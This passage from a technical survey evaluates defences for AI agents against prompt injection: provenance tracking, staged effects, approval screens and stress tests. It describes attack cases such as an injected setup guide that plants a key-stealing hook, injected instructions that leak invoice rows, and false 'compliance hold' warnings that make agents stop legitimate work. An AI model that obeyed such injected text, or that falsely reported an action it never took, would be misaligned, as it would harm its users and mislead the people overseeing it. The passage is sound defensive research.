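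where τ_cert(s) is the most trust that the procedure s can ever confer. In the example, the tag changes from ⟨{contact list}, TOOL_OUTPUT, ∅⟩ to ⟨{contact list, directory check}, USER, ∅⟩, provided that the deployer lets the directory check confer USER. The recipient's contract must also list the directory check as an accepted procedure.

The original sources stay on record. If the address had also passed through the supplier's web page, a contract that forbids web pages as a source would still block it, because a certificate for the trust level doesn't cover the use of a forbidden source.

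Fan and colleagues prove that a valid certificate can't erase a source, exceed its ceiling or serve a role outside its scope. This follows almost directly from the definition, and the deployer is still responsible for the quality of the procedure that issues certificates. A procedure that only asked a language model whether the address looked right could also issue formally valid certificates.

The published certificate also has no field for a particular call and no expiry date. An address certified as the target of an email could therefore be used as the target of a file share, if the file-sharing tool accepts the same procedure. A deployer should add the call's identifier and make each certificate valid for only one use. The experiments don't show how much certificates help in practice. In the controlled test, PACT already allowed every legitimate call without them.

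### Letting the agent work while an effect waits

Staging lets the agent keep working while its effects stay private. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user commits them. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. Staging works for files because the original survives. It can't undo a password leak, so YoloFS also gates sensitive reads.

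Kairos (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to network requests. It treats effects like database transactions, which take hold only when the system commits them. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and everything it writes to the user's working directory or sends over the network has to pass a monitor outside it. This includes the effects of any script the agent writes, which a check on tool calls alone would miss.

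For each effect, the monitor consults a policy with three questions. Does a rule forbid the effect? Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources? May its destination receive the data? The monitor refuses a forbidden effect and releases one that passes both of the other tests. It defers everything else:

- It applies a file change to a copy that only the agent sees.
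- It holds a request that would change something elsewhere, such as sending an email, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It can't postpone a request that fetches content, because the agent needs the answer, so it gets a decision before sending the request.

Later steps may build on a staged file or a stand-in reply, so the monitor holds those steps too. A "decision oracle" reviews the deferred effects before any of them becomes irreversible. The oracle can be a person, but in the tests it was a separate language model. Committing an effect applies the file change or sends the request. Aborting discards the effect, and the monitor tells the agent, which might otherwise report sending an email that was never sent.

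Holding an action back can produce evidence about whether it is safe. In the Kairos example, a coding agent reads a setup guide with instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include the same step. Kairos stages the hook and lets the agent carry on. When the hook runs, it tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The policy refuses that request, and the oracle then discards the hook. Holding an email to an unexplained address is less likely to produce such evidence, unless a later step happens to look up the manager.

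In Kairos, the oracle handles endorsement and declassification. It can release only what the policy deferred and can't override a refusal. Each release covers a single effect and leaves the labels on its values unchanged, so a second email to the same address has to wait for its own release.

#### How Kairos performed

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three benchmarks, including AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo, in which an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the benchmarks' own publications.

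| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

The researchers also ran a strict version on AgentDojo that refused every effect the policy would have deferred. It completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as they did against the full system. Refusing everything uncertain therefore lost half the useful work without measurably improving security. This is the best evidence so far that a release procedure is worth building.

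The tests covered the policy and the oracle but not the virtual machine, which an adapter replaced because the benchmarks simulate their tools. Each configuration ran only once. The policies also had no rules that forbid actions, so an address known to come from the supplier's page would have gone to the oracle, just as an address of unknown origin would. An operator who wants a firm refusal has to write a rule for it.

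The oracle reads untrusted content to reach its decisions, so attackers can target it too. The AutoDojo attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle mistook the document's instructions for the user's. Hempel and colleagues note that an attacker with knowledge of the oracle could succeed more often than the one they tested.

Holding effects also disrupted long tasks. Agents with Kairos completed 37.1% of users' tasks during attacks on AgentDyn, compared with 55.5% for agents without a defence. Tasks that had to continue after one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that had to continue after two or more kept 62%.

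### What an approval request has to show

If the system can't find the missing evidence, it may ask a person. The request should show the action, the exact value and the missing link, for example:

```
Action:       send one email (cannot be recalled)
Recipient:    d.reyes@example.com
Body:         summary of the supplier's page [view]
Your request: "email the summary to my manager"
Missing:      no record of where the recipient's address came from
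Options:      look up manager / type an address / send once / cancel
```

The software should fill in these fields from the frozen call, because a compromised model could describe the email falsely. Approval should apply only to the values on screen and lapse if any of them changes. The lookup comes first in the request because it produces evidence, whereas a click on "send once" may mean only that the address looked familiar.

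Showing a reviewer the exact call isn't always enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine. The reviewer can catch the problem only if the request shows what the file contains and what the user allowed.

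The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and a log in time order added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
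| Same facts, with the file's history linked to the pending action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last two screens showed the same facts, but only one linked them. After adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Linking the facts may help, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm it. When an unsafe request depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

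Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so approval is a weak substitute for a complete record. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor as an automatic gate that blocked violations and cases with missing evidence. For one agent, this reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly less harmless work.

#### Approval fatigue

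The volunteers spent about 20 minutes on the whole session. Someone who works with an agent every day sees far more requests, and answering twenty a day at 33 seconds each would take 11 minutes. Zhong and colleagues, who based YoloFS on an analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, write that users often approve everything blindly or switch to a mode that never asks. Repeated requests to run a command outside its sandbox lead some users to turn the sandbox off. Careful reading would not always help either, because a request to build a project shows an ordinary build command even if a malicious dependency will read the user's private key during the build.

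One remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. This works better for approving the steps themselves than for approving the values used in them. A user who approves "email the summary to my manager" hasn't approved the address that the agent will find later.

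Some requests for human approval are unavoidable for the most serious sinks. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by security specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud division. Under that guidance, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the system's confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. Fetching missing evidence automatically keeps the requests few enough for people to read.

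A company can test whether its reviewers still pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting proposals with significant errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The system blocks the planted proposals before they take effect. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company claims in its policy.

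### When an attacker wants the agent to stop

An attacker may also gain by preventing an action. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested this by putting false warnings, such as an "URGENT COMPLIANCE HOLD", into documents that agents read during legitimate tasks. It measured how often agents that completed a task without the warning failed it when the warning was present.

Telling the agents to prioritise caution made them much easier to stop. Across 51 tasks, the rate rose from 9.8% to 86.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

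Xiao then labelled the agents' data by how much they should trust its source and told the agents to verify a warning before obeying it. He tried this on 15 document tasks, first with truthful labels and then with forged ones. In a third condition, he also changed the official approval records.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro abstained | GPT-5.4 abstained | Gemini 3 Flash abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
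| Truthful labels | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Forged labels | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Forged labels and altered official records | 100% | 93% | 93% |

The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each differ by one task out of 15 between the first two rows, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result doesn't change. Transcripts that Xiao inspected show that the forged labels had little effect because the agents checked the warnings against the official records. In the last row, the records themselves showed that the action lacked approval, so stopping was correct. Forgery had a somewhat larger effect in a set of 16 publishing tasks, where it raised Gemini's abstention rate from 25% to 38%.

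These rates describe models that decide for themselves whether to stop. A check that follows recorded origins doesn't read the warning, so the words "compliance hold" can't change its decision on the supplier email. An attacker would have to interfere with the record. For example, printing the manager's correct address on the supplier's page could cause a string search to block a legitimate email. Kairos avoids this problem because it checks whether the address matches one from a trusted source. But its oracle reads untrusted content, and a false warning might cause it to refuse. Hempel and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their threat model, so their results don't show whether such an attack would work.

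A fresh lookup is a good way to resolve this kind of false alarm, because the attacker can't easily alter the contact list. If a deployer made every ambiguous verdict final, anyone who could damage the record could stop the agent's work.

### A deployed example: OpenAI's link check

ChatGPT's link check applies several of these responses when it can't establish that an address is safe. It loads an address automatically if an independent crawler has already seen exactly that address on the public web. OpenAI confirmed in January 2026 that the system otherwise treats the link as unverified and either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user before the link opens. The warning shows the address and explains that the address may include information from the conversation.

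OpenAI described the same choice in March 2026. When the system detects that the agent would send a third party information it learned in the conversation, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent find another way. The company calls these cases rare, but neither post gives the approval rate.

Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so its crawler can't supply evidence about their pages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, the app asks for confirmation of every link to such a site, so even a harmless site causes a pause.

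The check covers only data that leaves through the address itself. OpenAI says the check doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy or stop the page from misleading the user. Embrace The Red calls it a significant improvement but not a complete fix, because an agent's choice among addresses that are already public can still reveal a little information. The same researcher had earlier found that OpenAI's first version of the safeguard was missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

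## Measuring lost work, missed attacks and faulty tracking

A deployer who switches on a check like OpenAI's needs to know how much harmless work it stops and how many attacks it misses. If the check depends on provenance, the deployer also needs to know what it does when the provenance record is faulty.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it counts in the supplier task |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Harmless tasks completed ÷ all harmless tasks | The manager receives the summary |
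| Attack success rate | Attacks that reach their goal ÷ all attacks | The summary goes to an address the supplier chose |
| False-withholding rate | Legitimate guarded calls stopped ÷ all legitimate guarded calls | The check holds back an email to the right manager |
| Broken-record pass rate | Guarded calls that run despite a broken record ÷ all guarded calls with a broken record | The email goes out although nobody knows where the address came from |

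Researchers often report security instead of attack success, which is simply 100% minus the attack success rate.

Even a low false-withholding rate can make many tasks fail, because one task may need several guarded calls. If a check wrongly stops 5% of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, a task that needs four guarded calls will get all four through only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). An agent that can repair a withheld call, for example by looking up an address again, will do better.

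Allow and block rates are harder to interpret when a system leaves some runs undecided. Sequeira and Iqbal tested the rule-based version of Agent-Sentry without the language model that settles ambiguous cases. It reached no decision on 31.0% of runs. Among the rest, it allowed 85.1% of harmless runs and blocked 96.2% of attacks. If harmless runs were ambiguous as often as attacks, and the system allowed none of the ambiguous runs, it would have allowed only about 59% of harmless runs (0.851 × 0.69).

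None of the benchmark results below includes a broken-record pass rate, so a deployer has to measure that separately.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an assistant's tools in banking, Slack, travel and a general office workspace. It has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. An injection task is a goal that an attacker tries to achieve by planting text in the data the agent reads. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same setting gives 629 combinations. The benchmark includes functions that check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

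Sequeira and Iqbal criticise AgentDojo because its prompts leave every sensitive detail to an untrusted source. A typical prompt asks the agent to read payments.txt and pay the bill. They argue that a real user would give at least one detail, such as the account number. That may be right about ordinary use, but requests that leave everything to a file are the hardest for a provenance check to handle, and a benchmark without them would overstate how well the check works.

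CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In Costa and colleagues' own tests, FIDES failed on the file-driven banking tasks described earlier.

Other teams got much worse results from CaMeL. It completed 11.3–30.9% of the tasks in tests by Fan and colleagues, depending on the model, and 35.1–60.0% in tests by Li and colleagues. In Sequeira and Iqbal's tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, it completed 31.0% of tasks and blocked 99.3% of attacks. Li and colleagues also found that one group of attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against CaMeL with the model gpt-5.6-luna. That rate is hard to reconcile with CaMeL's design, in which text that arrives later can't add a step to the program. Differences in policies, prompts and models probably account for much of the variation, so a utility figure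 for CaMeL means little unless the reader knows who ran the test and how.

#### PACT on five models

Fan and colleagues compared PACT with their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL on all 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Each cell below gives utility, then how many of the 27 attacks succeeded, a count calculated from the reported percentages.

| Agent's model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
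|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6%, 2 | 19.6%, 3 | 11.3%, 0 | 18.6%, 0 or 1 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8%, 3 | 59.8%, 4 | 29.9%, 0 | 45.4%, 0 or 1 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4%, 1 | 50.5%, 1 | 29.9%, 0 | 38.1%, 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4%, 1 | 48.5%, 1 | 28.9%, 0 | 42.3%, 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.8%, 3 | 55.7%, 3 | 30.9%, 0 | 46.4%, 0 |

Two cells show "0 or 1" because the paper's text and table give different results. The text gives PACT 96.3% security with Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, which means one attack succeeded with each, while the table gives 100%. The headline claim of 100% security covers only what the paper calls the three strongest models. Qwen-plus is not among them, even though it completed the most tasks when no defence was used.

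With GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 58 of 97 tasks without a defence, 45 with PACT and 30 with CaMeL. PACT therefore kept about half of the work that CaMeL lost. These figures are rough because the sample is small. PACT's completion rate of 46.4% has a 95% interval of about 37% to 56%.

The security figures are much less informative, because only 10 of the 135 attacks on undefended agents succeeded. Even without a defence, GPT-4o mini achieved 88.9% security. FIDES let through 12 attacks, two more than with no defence, though chance could explain the difference.

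All five models were old by late 2026. A stronger agent might complete more tasks under any of these defences or find more ways around a blocked call, so the differences between the columns may not hold for newer models.

Fan and colleagues also tested PACT on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many dangers besides prompt injection. It blocked 74.7% of 881 unsafe cases and allowed 39.3% of 705 harmless ones. It stopped 90.1% of cases involving loss of property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation, probably because a false statement can do harm without changing any recipient, path or command.

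### PACE and the source of its gains

Li and colleagues tested PACE with newer models on eight benchmarks. They compared attack success rates separately for each model and type of attack, which gave 79 comparisons after exclusions. PACE had the lowest rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and did worse than a rival in 3. Compared with the undefended agent, it lost at most 2.92 percentage points of utility on any full benchmark. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, utility rose by 8 to 14 points.

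The AgentDojo results show the size of the improvement better than a count of columns does. The attack figures for each agent are for the type of attack that worked best against it.

| Agent's model | Attack success, without and with PACE | Utility, without and with PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% → 5.1% | 75.7% → 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% → 8.1% | 73.8% → 72.1% |

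PACE faced far more effective attacks than PACT did, although both evaluations used AgentDojo. PACE's 91.9% security with gpt-5.6-luna is therefore a bigger achievement than PACT's 100% with GPT-4o mini.

The 79 columns leave out PACE's worst result. In a test of data theft with gpt-5.6-luna, 30.8% of attacks that completed the first stage also completed the second, compared with 50.5% without a defence. The percentages imply 4 cases out of 13. Such a small sample is a fair reason to leave the column out of a ranking, but the omission makes the ranking incomplete.

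#### The adaptive attack

The researchers also let an attacker adapt to PACE, using 30 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace settings. A language model rewrote the injected text in rounds after seeing the agent's tool calls and PACE's decisions, with a limit of 50 attempts per pair. The attack succeeded on 21 of the 30 pairs against the undefended agent and on none against PACE. The rewritten injections still led the agent to propose the attacker's call 157 times, and PACE blocked it every time.

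However, all 30 attacks needed an action that the user's request hadn't authorised. An audit of all 629 AgentDojo pairs found that this was true of only 375. In the other 254, the user's request already covered the kind of call that the attacker wanted. The search included none of these harder pairs, and it left out banking, where they made up 84 of the 144 pairs. The result is good evidence that rewording an injection doesn't get an unauthorised call past PACE, but it doesn't show whether PACE would stop a forged invoice when the user has asked the agent to pay the bill.

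#### What happens without path tracking

PACE combines path tracking with a check of each call's effects against the user's request. A third component, boundary adaptation, adjusts how a call runs at execution time, which can avoid a refusal. Li and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these components on 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. Each cell gives attack success, then utility.

| Components switched on | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
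|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4%, 76.8% | 25.0%, 66.7% |
| Path tracking | 0.0%, 13.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0%, 64.6% | 1.7%, 36.7% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3%, 76.8% | 23.3%, 66.7% |
| Effect check and boundary adaptation | 0.0%, 66.2% | 0.0%, 31.7% |
| All three | 0.0%, 67.2% | 0.0%, 33.3% |

Path tracking stopped every attack in both columns because it blocked nearly everything, including legitimate work. The effect check stopped almost as many attacks and still let agents do most of the work on AgentDojo. When the effect check and boundary adaptation were both on, adding path tracking left both attack rates unchanged and raised utility by one or two points. On PASB, a benchmark of personal assistants, path tracking alone let 31.0% of attacks succeed, while the effect check alone stopped them all.

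The researchers credit most of the security gain to the effect check and say that the full combination shows no unique security benefit. PACE's strong results are therefore mainly evidence for comparing a call with what the user asked for, and little evidence for tracking where its data came from. WASP may be an exception, because adding path tracking to the other two components stopped the last successful attacks, but this affected only three of the 24 cases.

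On the AgentDyn cases in this test, the full system completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the three-point limit on lost utility, which comes from the full benchmarks, doesn't hold for these cases.

All these figures describe PACE-P, the lenient configuration. On AgentDyn, the remaining useful work depended on restoring calls that the path check had blocked. Restoring a call also restores the unsafe path, so the certified guarantee no longer applies, and PACE-C might complete far fewer tasks.

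### How far better design can reduce label creep

Path tracking blocked so much because of label creep. Almost every call eventually depended on something untrusted or protected. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this a developer can avoid by arranging the agents differently.

They used a simulation with no language model. Each task was a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, and the simulator divided the calls among several agents. Certain calls introduced a "sensitive" label. An agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task, even if it had only passed the data on, and nothing could remove a label. They measured the damage as

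loss = number of sensitive calls ÷ number of all calls,

where a call counts as sensitive if it introduces the label or runs in an agent that already has it.

An "untrusted" label would spread in the same way. In the supplier task, if one agent fetches the page, summarises it, looks up the manager and sends the email, the label arrives with the first call, so all four calls carry it and the loss is 4/4. If one agent fetches and summarises the page while another looks up the manager and sends the email, the loss can fall to 3/4, because the lookup is unlabelled if the second agent does it before receiving the summary. The email still carries the label because its body comes from the page.

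| What the researchers varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the task | 4 to 20 calls | Poorly connected networks fell further behind the ideal as tasks grew |
| Connections between agents | Star, ring, hierarchy, full mesh and five random networks | More direct links reduced the loss |
| Number of agents | 5 to 20 | More agents reduced the loss |
| Placement of sensitive tools | Spread at random or grouped in a few agents | Grouping reduced the loss |

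Direct links help because fewer agents have to relay other agents' data. In a star, a central agent relays everything, and once it has relayed one sensitive result, everything it relays afterwards is sensitive too. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal network with a direct link wherever one agent needed another's result. The ring lost about 3 points more than the ideal, and the full mesh matched it. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between link density and loss reached −0.96.

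Each extra link is another channel to monitor. A full mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, and a full mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise. If any two agents have a 30% chance of being linked, the network has about 70% fewer links than the full mesh. Grouping the sensitive tools adds no links, so it seems the better change to try first.

No arrangement of agents removed the loss. When 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss can't fall below 50%, because those ten calls count as lost in any network. This measure overstates the harm, since a call that reads a confidential file is lost work only if a policy blocks it. The simulation therefore can't predict how many tasks a real agent would fail. It does show that, within the model, some calls need labelled data and separating agents can't help them. For those calls, a deployer needs checks on individual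 arguments or a controlled release of the label. A more precise estimate of what influenced the call may also help, since it removed half of the label creep in Sightline's test.

### Complete records and the decisions that use them

The share of data that has a recorded origin can be a misleading measure of a tracker. *Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026) reports a case in which that share rose from 36.1% to 98.4% but neither of the two decisions that depended on the data changed.

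The data came from a production database with 194,620 rows, and no AI agent was involved. Two routines read the database to check whether a repair had worked, and both reported success. But one relied on 24 values that the system itself had written. The other read 8 rows, also written by the system, and none of them were among the 45 rows it was supposed to check. Together, the routines used 32 rows.

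Jeon tried three remedies on a frozen copy:

- A wider set of labels for how each row arose raised coverage to 98.4%. It gave names to another 121,296 rows, none of which the two routines used.
- A single entry point that required a known origin refused 3,070 recorded writes. None of the 32 rows was among them.
- A filter let the routines use only genuine observations. Both verdicts changed from "pass" to "undetermined", because the database contained no observations at all.

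The filter stopped a routine from reporting success without evidence, which is what an ambiguous verdict should do. The original routines could return only true or false, so they could not mark a result as ambiguous.

Jeon's test shows that coverage can mislead, but not how often, because it involved one deployment with two decisions and he was testing remedies he had proposed himself. An agent's log might have a source for 98% of its values while the missing 2% includes every email recipient. A deployer should therefore calculate coverage over the guarded arguments, separately for each sink, and count an argument as covered only if its whole chain reaches an identified source.

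### Breaking the record on purpose

Even good coverage doesn't show what the check does when a record fails. The most direct test is to damage records deliberately and see which calls still run.

1. Collect recorded runs that contain guarded calls, both harmless ones and attacks.
2. Replace every real sink with a stand-in that notes whether the call would have run, so that the test sends no mail and moves no money.
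3. Replay the runs unchanged, and keep the harmless calls that the check permits and the attack calls that it refuses.
4. Copy each run and introduce one fault per copy, at a point before the check reads the record.
5. Replay the copies and count the guarded calls that reach the stand-in, separately for each sink and each kind of fault.

For the supplier email, the faults and correct results might be as follows.

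| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Delete the link from the recipient to the contact lookup | Withhold |
| Delete every link behind the recipient | Withhold |
| Make a link point to a step that doesn't exist | Withhold |
| In an attack run, delete the link from the recipient to the supplier's page | Refuse or withhold |
| Remove the label on who may read a paragraph in the body | Withhold |
| Relabel the supplier's page as the contact list | The check can't detect this, so the email runs |

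The second fault would expose the weakness in a system like ARM, which gives the highest trust to a call with no recorded data behind it. The fourth fault is harder to detect when the email address has two sources. If the name came from the contact list and the domain from the supplier's page, deleting the link to the page leaves only the link to the contact list, and the check will permit the email. A record that also stores how many inputs each value had would reveal that a link is missing.

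The last fault tests how much the system depends on correct labels. Fan and colleagues examined four kinds of error in PACT's contracts and found that its cautious defaults at least partly contained three of them, including missing specifications. The defaults did not protect against a tool whose output was labelled as more trustworthy than it was. A deployer should leave this fault out of the broken-record pass rate, because the record looks complete, and use the result to decide which tools' labels a person should check.

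A test needs faults that reach each part of the check. The entry point that Jeon tested had four stages, and the first made all 3,070 refusals. No bad row reached the other three, so the test doesn't show whether they work. Similarly, if an email check always stops at a missing recipient, the test never exercises its handling of the body.

Such a test has partial precedents. Li and colleagues tested PACE against forged tokens, outdated certificates and other altered inputs, with 20 variants of each. They say these tests cover how the parts fit together, but not whether the graph is complete. Fan and colleagues gave PACT wrong argument roles at increasing rates. With 10% of roles wrong, security was 94.5% and utility 95.5%. With 30% wrong, they fell to 88.0% and 86.0%. A deployer could plot the same kind of curve for missing links by deleting 1%, 5% and then 10% of them.

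Replay gives every version of the check identical calls. Sequeira and Iqbal chose it because a live agent would behave differently each time. But a replayed agent can't respond to a refusal. In AGATE's mailbox test, the agent made the dangerous call after rewriting one that the check had refused, and a replay would not have produced that dangerous call. Some designs can't be replayed at all, including CaMeL, which has to write its own program. The deployer should therefore repeat a smaller set of faults with live agents and stand-in sinks.

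### What zero failures means

A test with no failures doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. Suppose a defence fails on each attack with probability p, and the attacks are independent. The chance that it stops all n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a defence stops all 27 attacks in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 10.5%. PACT's perfect score on AgentDojo with a single model is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about one in ten.

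| Result with no failures | Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| PACT on AgentDojo, one model | 27 | 10.5% |
| The same test, if only three attacks would have worked on GPT-4o mini | 3 | 63.2% |
| PACE against the adaptive search | 30 | 9.5% |
| The same search, counting only pairs where it beat the undefended agent | 21 | 13.3% |
| PACT in a seven-day trial, attacks | 13 | 20.6% |
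| PACT in the same trial, harmless calls wrongly blocked | 267 | 1.1% |

The second and fourth rows matter because an attack that the model would have ignored anyway doesn't test the defence. By that standard, PACT's result with GPT-4o mini is almost no evidence of how often PACT fails, while PACE's adaptive result is fairly reliable.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumption of independence because they learn from each refusal rather than picking attacks at random from a benchmark. The bound applies only to further attacks of the kind in the test. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks beat defences that had stopped nearly all the attacks in a fixed set.

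The bound is easier to justify for the link-deletion test, because the deployer chooses the faults and can draw them at random. To show with 95% confidence that the system runs fewer than 1% of calls with broken records, the deployer needs 299 trials without a failure, or 2,995 for 0.1%. The trials should come from different runs and different tools. Fifty faults in copies of the same supplier email are closer to one trial than to fifty, because a coding error that lets one through will probably let the rest through.
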